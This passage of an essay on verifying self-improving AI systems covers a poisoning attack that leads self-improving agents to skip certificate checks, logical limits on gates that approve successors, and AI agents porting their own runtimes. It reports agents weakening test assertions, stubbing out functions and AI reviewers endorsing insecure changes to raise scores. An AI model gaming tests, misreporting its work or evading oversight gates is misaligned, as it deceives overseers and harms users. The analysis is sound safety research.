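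The attacker could supply only the practice tasks, and an agent could pass them only by writing code that skipped the certificate check. Roesner and Kohno then gave each evolved agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each, where the check worked normally and skipping it would let an attacker intercept the connection. SICA and Hyperagents each wrote 30 programs, all of which skipped the check. The attack failed on the Darwin Gödel Machine until the researchers changed its instructions, which had discouraged improvements tailored to particular tasks.

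With SICA, the attack worked on both Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a team had used these two models as independent checks on each other but let both learn from the same tasks, both would have agreed on the same insecure code.

Roesner and Kohno also continued evolving one contaminated version of each agent on clean tasks. All three got perfect scores on those tasks but still skipped the check in 28, 30 and 30 of the 30 ordinary programs. Like a bootstrap test, the scores did not reveal this, because an agent that skips the check can still fetch a web page. A more general set of security tasks did not remove the habit either. Tasks designed to penalise it reduced the numbers to 8, 0 and 0, but only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely.

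Unlike Thompson's backdoor, this one was easy to see because the instruction or tool was in the agent's own files, where a person could have read it. SICA has a committee of three AI reviewers, but with Qwen, all three endorsed skipping the check because doing so raised the score. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer whose only job was to veto security problems, it approved the change in the first round and rejected it in the next. A person, or a rule that doesn't depend on the score, should have the final decision on such changes.

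Agents that started from the original version and saw only clean tasks never skipped the check. If people suspect contamination, going back to an old, trusted copy and repeating the improvements is therefore safer than trying to clean up the current agent. Like Wheeler's method, this relies on a starting point that the suspect system could not have influenced.

### What would count as source code for trained weights?

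Tampering is harder to find in a successor's weights, because people cannot read them as they can read an agent's instructions. Each part of Wheeler's method has a rough counterpart in training:

| Compiler | Trained model | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, its order, the training code, settings and random numbers | Far too much for people to read |
| Suspect compiler | The training pipeline, including any older model that writes data or grades answers | The older model's influence is hard to trace |
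| Second compiler | A pipeline with an unrelated model in those roles | Even an honest replacement leads to different weights |
| Comparison of bits | Comparison of behaviour | Covers only the inputs that somebody tried |

The record has to include the order of the data because researchers have subverted a model by changing only that order, as Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* notes. Researchers have also demonstrated that neural networks can be tampered with while they are being compiled.

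Training can in principle be made reproducible, as software builds can. If a company records all the inputs and fixes the order of every calculation, outsiders with the same type of chip could repeat the training and get the same weights. Repeating a whole run would be extremely expensive, but they could repeat short stretches between saved copies of the weights. Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and they repeat 50 at random. They would have about a 96% chance of detecting tampering if it affected 60 stretches, but only a 5% chance if it affected one.

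This would show that the weights came from the recorded inputs. It would not catch an older model that had put something harmful into the training data, because the harmful data would be part of the record. That case is the closest to Thompson's attack, because people write clean instructions for the successor and the older model turns them into examples and grades that also pass on its own faults.

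Replacing the older model with an unrelated one is a less conclusive test than replacing a compiler. In Wheeler's method, the second compiler's peculiarities affect N but not N's output, because a correct deterministic compiler's output depends only on the source. A successor model, however, learns from the particular examples and grades it receives, so the replacement model's peculiarities affect the successor too. Even two honest pipelines would produce different successors, so differences alone would not show whether either older model had tampered with its successor.

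Even a perfect match would be less useful for a model than for a compiler. Wheeler's method is useful because people can then read the source to find out what the compiler does, but nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading its training data. The LessWrong post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* treats weights as code that nobody wrote, and concludes that people need mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a network's weights carry out. But the post also cites *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, and if backdoors can be undetectable, examining the weights may not be enough either.

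Checking the older model's contributions before training is more promising than comparing two finished successors. If the older model grades answers, an unrelated model can grade a sample of the same answers, and people can review each disagreement. This could miss a fault that both graders share, or one spread thinly over millions of grades. But a person can judge a disagreement about one answer, and can rarely do so for a difference between two sets of weights.

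## Mathematical limits on a system approving its own replacement

A system that keeps replacing itself needs a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed new version. If new versions arrive often, people will want the gate to run automatically. Results in logic, some from the 1930s, limit what any automatic gate can do. Most of these results apply to gates that must accept every good version and reject every bad one. The limits are much weaker for a gate that protects a safety property, because it can reject some good versions.

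### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

No algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it would ever delete a file without approval. Suppose a checker could. For any program M, we could write a second program that simulates M and deletes a file without approval if and only if M finishes. Running the checker on the second program would then show whether M finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine that for every program.

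The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Engineers can therefore build a gate that checks the text. If a language has only one instruction for deleting files, the gate can require that instruction to appear only inside the permission check. It will reject some harmless programs, such as one with a delete instruction elsewhere that never runs, but every program it accepts will delete files only from inside the permission check.

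Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a gate could check every state a program can reach. This rarely helps, because 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita compares the problem to chess, which is finite but has far too many positions to search.

He also applies Rice's theorem to rebuilding. He treats self-modification as a function that turns each program into its successor, and proves that, for a broad class of such functions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a safety property will survive the next step. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out a single method that works for every program. People can still prove properties of particular systems. Milawa, for example, changes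 its proof checker at every level, and each change comes with a proof that the new checker is faithful to the first.

### A candidate that does the opposite of what the gate decides

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of argument to a gate that compares an old version p with a candidate q. In the paper, a program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate V must always finish, with V(p, q) = 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

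No gate can be both. To prove this, Moser and colleagues take an old version p that outputs 0, so its score is 0. They then construct a candidate q that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q), where q is its own code.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The gate always finishes, so q does too.

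| Gate's decision on q | q's output | q's score | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a version that is no better (not sound) |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected a real improvement (not complete) |

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem, but they add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by predicting its decision, much as an AI system might learn to please a reviewer.

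Judging every candidate is impossible, and so is the easier task of picking one improvement from a list whenever the list contains any. This holds even if the gate can read the code that generates the list. Moser and colleagues construct a generator whose one promising candidate again does the opposite of what the gate decides. They checked both proofs in Lean.

They also consider several ways of making the gate harder to predict:

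- **Randomness.** Suppose the gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on any pair. Someone could simulate every possible sequence of flips and take the majority decision. This would give a perfect gate without randomness, which cannot exist.
- **Secrecy.** A candidate cannot run a gate whose code it lacks. The gate still fails on some candidate, but an attacker will find it harder to construct one. This protection weakens as the attacker sees more of the gate's decisions.
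- **Memory.** A gate might change with experience, but in each state it is an ordinary gate, and some candidate defeats it.

The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not an algorithm in the required sense. But they also give no reason to think a person would always be right.

The two mistakes in the table have very different consequences. A gate that rejects q misses an improvement, while a gate that accepts q installs a version that fails its task. If the gate checks for safety, engineers can design it to reject any version whose safety is in doubt.

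### Time limits bring back guarantees but allow drift

Moser and colleagues show that a perfect gate becomes possible if the score includes a time limit, so that a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The gate runs each program in a finite list of candidates for T steps and picks the first one that beats the old version.

The contrary candidate no longer works. It has to run the gate, which simulates candidates for T steps and so takes more than T steps itself. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0. For the same reason, a real evaluation is safer if the candidate has too little computing time to simulate its evaluator.

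The guarantee covers only the score with the time limit, and that score can move in the opposite direction from the true one. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of updates in which each new version solves one more task quickly but gives up a task that the previous version solved slowly. With ten tasks, the chain looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly to count | Not solved | Total solved |
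|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because the score rises from 0 to 5, even though the system loses half of what it could originally do. None of the versions tries to deceive the gate. A rule that no version may fail a task its predecessor passed would not prevent this loss, because the lost tasks had never counted as passed.

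An agent could lose a safety property in the same way. Suppose an agent reviews its work for security problems only after a long task, and the tests end before that review. An update that drops the review would make the agent faster without worsening its test results.

Moser and colleagues recommend a short limit for each update and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer one. In the table, a long enough limit would reveal the loss after a single update. The long evaluation should compare the current version with the original as well as with its predecessor, because each of many small losses could look acceptable on its own. Nobody yet knows how fast the true score could fall if the system learns when the long evaluations happen and adapts to them.

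### Gates that demand a proof

A gate can be sound without a time limit if it accepts a candidate only with a proof that the candidate keeps the required safety properties, as in proof-carrying code. Checking a proof always takes finite time, and if the logic is sound and the checker has no bugs, the gate never accepts a version that lacks those properties.

A gate that approves a new program q only with a proof that q improves on the current program p will miss some real improvements. The proof may require showing that p never finishes, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind. Moser and colleagues conclude that such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

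This is less of a problem than it may seem, because the engineer doesn't need a proof for one particular candidate and can rewrite it until a proof succeeds. The false alarms in Kim and colleagues' tests came from undefined behaviour, not from unprovable truths.

The gate can also require proof only that the new version follows the safety rule, and use ordinary tests to check whether it is better. If the tests are wrong, people get a version that is less useful than expected but still follows the rule.

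The best-known design with a proof-demanding gate is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set out how it works. The machine starts with a program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms describing its hardware, its environment, its rewards and its starting state. The search program looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

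expected utility if the machine makes the rewrite now > expected utility if it continues searching

If the machine finds a proof that a rewrite is more useful than continuing to search, it makes the rewrite, which may replace almost all of its software, including the search program. Continuing to search could lead to a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

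The rewrite is only as good as the axioms, so a machine whose axioms misdescribe its hardware could validly prove from them that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement. The utility function would also have to include every safety property people care about, because the machine will trade away anything the function leaves out.

No practical system works this way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note that current self-improving systems use measured performance instead of proofs, even when they keep the name "Gödel machine". The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the agents that Roesner and Kohno attacked, relies on benchmark scores and has none of the original design's guarantees.

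### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The proof is hardest to find when the new version will base its own decisions on proofs. The old version then has to show that the new version's reasoning is reliable. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem makes this difficult.

Let S be a consistent proof system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and write □A for "S proves A". It would be natural for S to trust itself, that is, to prove □A → A (if S proves A, then A is true) for every statement A. Löb showed that S can prove this only for statements that it can already prove:

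If S proves □X → X, then S proves X

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the three facts about S that the proof uses:

- If S proves A, then S also proves □A.
- S proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- S proves that □A implies □□A.

The proof also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if S proves L, then X", or □L → X. Now suppose that S proves □X → X.

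1. S proves that L implies □L → X. By the first two facts, S also proves that □L implies □(□L → X).
2. By the third fact, □L implies □□L. Combining this with step 1, S proves □L → □X.
3. S proves □X → X by assumption, so it proves □L → X.
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so S proves L. By the first fact, S proves □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, S proves X.

As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes, a proof system can't prove that its proofs of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove the statement. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove that 0 = 1.

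In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out what this means for an AI that builds its successor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in S that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable agent that follows the same rule and also uses S. By reading the successor's code, the old agent can prove that the successor will act only when S proves the action safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs

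□(the action is safe) → the action is safe

By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for actions it can already prove safe. The old agent would have to find a separate proof for each action, but it doesn't know which actions a more capable successor will choose. As Kumar (2017) puts it, one can reason only abstractly about a more powerful reasoner.

The old agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. If it uses S plus the axiom "everything S proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses S alone, but that successor cannot approve another like itself. With ten such axioms stacked, the chain lasts ten generations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes this need for each agent's theory to be weaker than its predecessor's as the Löbian obstacle. An AI meant to improve itself would therefore have to keep giving up some of its ability to reason.

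### Attempts to get around the obstacle

The obstacle has exceptions. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

However, a simple way of loosening the rules on self-trust can let an agent put off an important task forever, as Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose an agent has to install a security update, and any day will do. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will follow the same rule it does, and will act, or choose to wait, only if it can prove that the update will eventually be installed. It trusts that proof, concludes that the update will be installed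 and does nothing. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so no version ever installs the update. Approaches that avoid this paradox can block obviously safe rewrites, so Fallenstein and Soares were looking for an approach between the two.

One solution is to accept a stronger assumption openly. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, did this in HOL4, the proof assistant that the CakeML team used. They worked with two copies of HOL4's logic. They used the outer copy to reason about the inner one, which they had defined as a mathematical object. Their goal was a rule that if the inner logic proves a statement, the statement is true in the outer logic. The argument has two parts:

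- Earlier work had proved that anything the inner logic proves is true in every model of that logic, where a model is a mathematical structure that gives each symbol a meaning.
- Fallenstein and Kumar built a particular model and wrote a program that proves, one statement at a time, that the statement means the same inside the model as outside.

To build the model, Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume the existence of a "large cardinal", an infinite size so great that the usual ways of building larger sets from smaller ones never reach it. Set theorists study this assumption widely, but nobody can derive it from the standard axioms. The inner logic lacks the assumption, so it can't apply the same rule to a third copy. They therefore extended the method by assuming an infinite series of such cardinals. An engineer can then use the rule repeatedly to verify a system that replaces itself, including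 the mechanism that does the replacing.

They showed that a proof assistant can carry out this reasoning in full. This requires a mathematical assumption, which most engineers would probably accept more readily than the claim that an AI's environment matches its axioms. Kumar himself thought in 2017 that proofs about AI systems were still premature, because it was unclear what the specifications should be.

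Another possibility is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They ask when an agent has no reason to change its own properties. For one theory of decision-making, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. For a more realistic theory, in which the agent chooses one action at a time, they also have to assume that it never gets stuck in a bad combination of choices, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Because the conclusion covers only strict preferences, an agent that is indifferent between keeping a safeguard and dropping it might still drop it.

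### A fixed checker outside the system

In practice, people can avoid most of this difficulty by following Chlipala's suggestion to choose one proof system at the start and require every later version to come with a proof in that system. The proof checker has to run on a machine that the AI cannot control, but the old version does not have to trust the new one.

The proof covers what the new code can do. For example, it might show that every deletion passes through the permission check. It doesn't have to show that the new version will reason well.

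Because of Löb's theorem, the checker's logic still can't prove that all its own results are true, so the people who install it have to believe this for other reasons. They do this once, and the amount they have to trust does not grow as the AI becomes more capable. Mathematicians are in the same position with their usual axioms.

The AI can't replace the logic with a better one, though it can use any reasoning to find a proof as long as the final proof follows the old rules. This seems a minor drawback, since Milawa shows that much more powerful checkers can still accept only what a fixed logic can prove. Repairing the checker requires more care. The bugs found in Rocq and Lean in 2026 show that people will sometimes need to replace it, and they should make that decision rather than leave it to the AI.

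Gumbau Mezquita argues that handing verification to another system leads to an infinite regress, because a supervisor that can audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which needs its own supervisor. This is a serious objection to a supervisor that has to predict everything another system will do. But a proof checker has a much easier job and can be far less capable than the system that wrote the proof.

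A fixed checker still can't settle whether a successor is honest, since nobody has defined honesty exactly.

### Gates that classify and gates that prove

Many proposed changes alter a model's weights, and a company would more likely check those changes with a classifier than with a proof of safety. The classifier measures some features of the new version and predicts whether it is safe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares the two methods over a long series of changes.

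He considers two rates for each gate: δ, the chance that it accepts an unsafe change, and the chance that it accepts a safe one. The total risk budget is the sum of δ over all the steps. If a budget of 1 is spread evenly over a million steps, δ is one in a million at each step.

Scrivens assumes that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. The best possible classifier accepts every change above some cut-off. Limiting the chance of accepting an unsafe change to one in a million puts the cut-off 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That is 3.75 above the safe average, so the classifier accepts only about 87 of every million safe changes.

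For a gate that proves safety, Scrivens gives a figure of about 500,000, assuming the gate can prove half of the safe changes to be safe. The gate never accepts an unsafe change, so it need not become stricter as the number of steps grows.

The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the classifier separates the two groups. Scrivens' formula gives these limits for the same budget and number of steps:

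| Distance between the averages, in standard deviations | Most safe changes accepted, out of a million |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 600,000 |

Scrivens measured distances between 0.059 and 0.091 in three control systems, so a classifier would be nearly useless there. But at a distance of five, it would accept more changes than his proving gate. The budget is also strict, because it limits the expected number of mistakes to one even if every proposal is unsafe. If only 1% of proposals were unsafe, a δ of one in 10,000 would give the same expected number of mistakes and raise the limit at a distance of one from 87 to about 3,200.

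Scrivens also proves that if δ shrinks quickly enough over an endless series of changes, for example in proportion to 1/n², the expected number of safe changes that the classifier accepts is finite, so the system eventually stops improving. The exceptions he notes include some schedules on which δ shrinks more slowly and cases where safe and unsafe changes do not overlap.

### The safe region has to come from somewhere

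The gate that Scrivens uses as his example of proof is simple. It starts from weights that people have already verified as safe with a margin m. In the case of a robot, m could be the smallest distance between its path and any obstacle. The engineer also needs a number L that limits how much the path can shift when the weights change by a given amount. The gate accepts any new weights within a distance of

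r = m / L

of the verified ones. Inside that ball, the path shifts by less than m, so the robot can't hit an obstacle in any of the situations that people checked.

The comparison with classifiers is therefore uneven. Scrivens assumes that the classifier sees features in which safe and unsafe changes are mixed everywhere, so it can't find a region that contains only safe ones. He gives the proving gate such a region. A classifier that could measure the distance to the verified weights could use the same cut-off and do equally well. The gate's advantage comes from having a region verified in advance, which is the hard part for a language model.

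The ball also limits how far the system can improve, because the system must stay within r of its starting point no matter how many changes it accepts. To go further, people must verify a new starting point by some other method and draw a new ball around it. Scrivens calculates that about 3.5 training steps fit inside the ball for a model the size of GPT-2, an old and small language model, and only 2.3 for one with seven billion weights. People would therefore need to verify the model again after two or three steps.

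Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, changing 147,456 added weights. All 50 changes he tested inside the ball were safe, while 8 of the 100 he tested outside it were not. He counted a change as safe if the model's error in predicting ordinary text, by a standard measure, less than doubled, so a model could meet that definition while giving dangerous advice. He also estimated L by testing 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five. With so many weights, those tests could easily miss a direction in which a small change has a large effect, and an AI searching for a harmful change inside the ball might find it. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that every change inside the ball is safe for GPT-2. For smaller systems, with up to 17,408 adjustable numbers, Scrivens calculated L instead of estimating it.

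### Rules that the system can rewrite

All these guarantees assume that the gate stays in place. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that a program can't itself guarantee this if it contains a complete description of itself and can simulate, evaluate and rewrite any part of its own code. For any safety rule stored in such a program, some sequence of working versions ends with one that lacks the rule.

Adding code to guard the rule doesn't help, because the program can rewrite that code too. It can even replace the code that does the rewriting and still work at every stage. To do this, it stores the new code as inactive data, switches control to it and then overwrites the old code.

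The theorem shows that such a sequence exists, but it doesn't show that the program will follow it. The proof uses an evaluator that approves every change, whereas a program with a strict evaluator might never remove its safety rule. The result also follows fairly directly from the assumption that the program can write to all of its code. Still, it corrects the common mistake of treating a rule as fixed because it is written in code. A rule is fixed only if the system cannot modify the stored rule or the mechanism that enforces it.

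Zhang, Yuan and Zhang therefore want the rule enforced by something outside the program, such as separate hardware or a runtime the program can't edit. They also want people to be able to veto changes. A company could keep an agent's proof checker, permission check and record of approved versions on a separate machine. The program that starts the agent would also run there, and would refuse to start any version the checker had not approved. The agent could propose changes to any of these, but only a person could install them.

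An agent that can alter even one of these parts could get around the others. For example, if it can edit the program that starts it, it can launch a version that the checker never saw. Outside enforcement also covers only actions that must pass through it. It can stop an agent from deleting a file, but a successor's dishonest answers use the same permitted channel as honest ones.

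## AI agents that ported the software they run on

In 2026 Anthropic and GitHub used AI agents to port software that the agents themselves depend on. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar project at Microsoft, which moved the runtime of its agent product Copilot Cowork from Python to Rust while customers were using it. Engineers on these projects relied mainly on tests and on comparisons with the old version, so the results show how well those methods work on large systems.

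### The Messages API: 98% of tests, a quarter of real inputs

Anthropic reports that traffic on its Messages API, which Claude Code also uses, grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and fall 2026. Moving the API from Python to Rust cut processor use by 70%, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). After Claude's first week of coding, Anthropic spent months checking the result. *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (Smith, 2026) concludes that generating code is becoming easier than proving that it works.

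In April, the Rust version passed about 98% of its tests. But when Anthropic compared the two versions on inputs from production, only about a quarter of the results matched.

Part of the gap comes from how the two figures count errors. A test usually looks at one feature, while a comparison of whole responses fails if anything in them differs. Suppose a typical request uses 30 features, and the port gets each one exactly right 95.5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole response matches is then

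0.955³⁰ ≈ 0.25

The 98% was a poor guide to how the port would behave in use. However, a match rate of 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of customers would have received a useless answer, because a single field with the wrong format in three quarters of responses would produce the same rate.

The tests had also become less demanding. An audit found more than 100 weakened assertions, the parts of a test that check the result. If a test requires an exact error message, for example, an agent can make it pass by requiring only that some error occurs. The test keeps its name and still counts towards the total, so the pass rate rises without any improvement in the port.

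Anthropic's guide *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* recommends that when agents rewrite tests for a port, other agents check for weakened assertions. The team should then run the tests on the original code, where they should pass, and on deliberately broken code, where they should fail. The last step matters most here because a weakened test still passes on the original code.

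Engineers can also break the code deliberately to estimate roughly how much the tests miss. If they plant 50 faults in a permission check and the tests catch 40, the tests would probably miss about a fifth of similar faults. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the true share could be higher. Somebody other than the agent that wrote the port should choose the faults, because the agent may choose only kinds it already thought to test for.

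### Replaying one reply to two versions

When the old and new API each call the model separately, the same request will probably get two different replies, because the model picks its words at random. The engineers could not tell from comparing the replies whether a difference came from the port or from the model.

Anthropic instead replayed a single model reply to both versions. The method works because the software around the model does two separate jobs. It turns a customer's request x into a prompt, and it turns the model's reply m into a response for the customer. Write P for the first job and R for the second. The port matches the original on this request if

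P_old(x) = P_new(x) and R_old(x, m) = R_new(x, m)

Using the same m on both sides of the second equation removes the randomness. It also avoids paying for a second reply.

Checking only the second equation would miss differences in the prompts. Both versions could process a reply to the old version's prompt identically, even though the new version would have sent the model a different prompt. Engineers therefore have to compare the prompts as well, and even very small differences count.

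An emoji is enough to cause one. Software often passes data to a model as JSON, a standard text format, and JSON allows two ways of writing an emoji:

| How the software writes the emoji | Text that goes into the prompt |
|---|---|
| As the character itself | `{"status": "done 🎉"}` |
| As an escape code | `{"status": "done \ud83c\udf89"}` |

Python's standard JSON library writes an emoji as an escape code by default, while the JSON library that most Rust programs use writes the emoji itself. An ordinary program that decodes the JSON gets the same emoji either way. A language model receives the undecoded text, so it gets twelve characters from the Python version and one from the Rust version. It will usually understand both, but the different input slightly changes the probabilities of its possible replies, even though the weights are the same. A test that decodes the JSON first would not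 find the difference.

When the old and new versions gave different answers, teams of Claude agents found the cause and fixed it. The agents may share the translator's misunderstandings, but the expected answers still come from the old API. The evidence is weaker if the agents can also edit the comparison, because an agent could remove thousands of mismatches by setting it to ignore a field. Ignoring a field is sometimes right, for instance when it contains the time, but a person should approve each exception because it weakens the check on every request.

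Engineers can also use replay on an agent's runtime by recording the model's replies and the output of every command, then feeding both to the old and new versions. This holds the environment fixed and compares one trace at a time. If the new version asks for a command that the old one never ran, the recording contains no output for it, so the replay has to stop. Engineers can still learn from that first difference, but they can't use the rest of the recording.

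An engineer can test the permission check with invented model replies, such as one containing a request to delete a file without approval, either on its own or hidden in a long chain of harmless commands. Both the original software and the port should block the request. Real traffic contains few such replies, since today's model may almost never produce them. A successor might, so invented replies test the permission check better than recordings do.

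### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

GitHub's Copilot agents share a program, the Copilot runtime, that manages their sessions, calls the model and runs the model's tool calls. Toub (2026) describes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* how he led its move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Jovanović (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that coding agents wrote most of the code, at a cost of roughly $120,000. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime is 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it runs as a separate process. It is 6 to 21 times as fast when it runs inside the program that uses it, which is still an optional setting.

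The team replaced the runtime piece by piece. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) explains that the old and new parts worked together through N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call code in other languages, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions throughout. The port arrived in 128 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review). Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026) reports that the existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code the whole time. These tests operate the complete product as a user would, so they don't depend on the language it is written in.

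Replacing one part at a time makes a fault easier to locate, because if a test fails after a pull request, the cause is probably in that pull request. But users run many mixtures of old and new code during the port, and each mixture can have faults that neither the original nor the finished port has. The source also changed while the agents were translating it, because the rest of the team kept adding features.

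The batches were still large, averaging 6,250 lines each (800,000 lines over 128 pull requests). The code that coordinates sessions took 15 agent sessions working on separate branches. People reviewed the work, but Jovanović stresses that no human read all of the Rust. At 500 lines an hour, reading it once would take one person 1,600 hours, or 40 full working weeks, almost three times as long as the port itself.

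GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the code and built the connections to other software. Their involvement makes the result somewhat more reassuring than the slogan suggests, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the quality came from the agents.

The case is close to a system rebuilding itself, since Copilot agents wrote the runtime for Copilot agents. A runtime controls which tools an agent can use. If developers run the agents on the partly ported runtime during the later stages of a port, a missing restriction could affect the agents that are writing the rest. Running those agents on the last fully tested release avoids the problem and takes little extra effort.

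### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun, the program that executes Claude Code's JavaScript, is the best documented of the three. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, directing it through Claude Code. Claude Code already ran on Bun, so it produced the next version of the software it runs on.

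The old Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because its code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner started the port to Rust on 3 May and merged it on 14 May, and the model use cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

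He asked for a line-by-line translation that kept the old structure, so that people who knew the Zig version could still find their way around. The work went through several stages:

1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns with Rust ones. Agents also listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial. Anthropic's migration guide reports that this revealed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread across all 1,448 files.
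3. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.
4. Agents fixed some 16,000 compiler errors, then crashes, then failing tests.

The two reviewers did not see the writer's conversation because, according to Sumner, an agent that has written code is biased toward getting it accepted. But the reviewers were also Claude, so they could still share the writer's mistakes.

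When Sumner told the agents to get every component to compile, some took shortcuts and replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Others wrote long comments to justify doubtful workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and this behaviour stopped within hours. Empty functions would probably have failed the tests later, but only where tests existed.

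Bun's tests were much stronger evidence than most projects have. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on both the original and the port. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. The port passed all the tests on every platform before the merge. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any, and that he confirmed himself that they were running.

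### Mistakes in lines that look the same

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and failed after it. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently in each.

One of them involved an assertion in the program itself. In Zig, the line

`assert(insertStale(file) == expected)`

calls `insertStale`, which adds a file to a list, and then checks the result. The agents translated `assert` as Rust's `debug_assert!`. Rust removes everything inside a `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive, including the call. The file never reached the list, and a feature that reloads web pages during development sometimes broke. It worked in the developers' own builds, where Rust keeps the line.

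The same mistake in a permission check would be dangerous. Suppose the original contains `assert(askUser(command) == approved)`. A line-by-line port could ask for approval in every test build and never ask in the released version. A reviewer comparing the two lines would see almost identical text. Engineers can catch this by testing the exact file they will release.

Another regression began when an agent set the block size in a table of file names to 64 instead of the original 2,048, with a comment that the number was a placeholder. The change reduced the number of names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. It also exposed an old error that the port had copied from the Zig code, where the program went one position past the end of a list. On Linux and macOS, the Zig version would have written to the wrong memory without warning. The Rust version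 detected the error and stopped.

The placeholder got past the writer, the reviewers and over a million checks, although the agent had labelled it. Searching a finished port for comments that mention temporary values takes almost no effort. Under Anthropic's guide, agents mark every uncertain translation with a standard phrase, which makes the search even easier.

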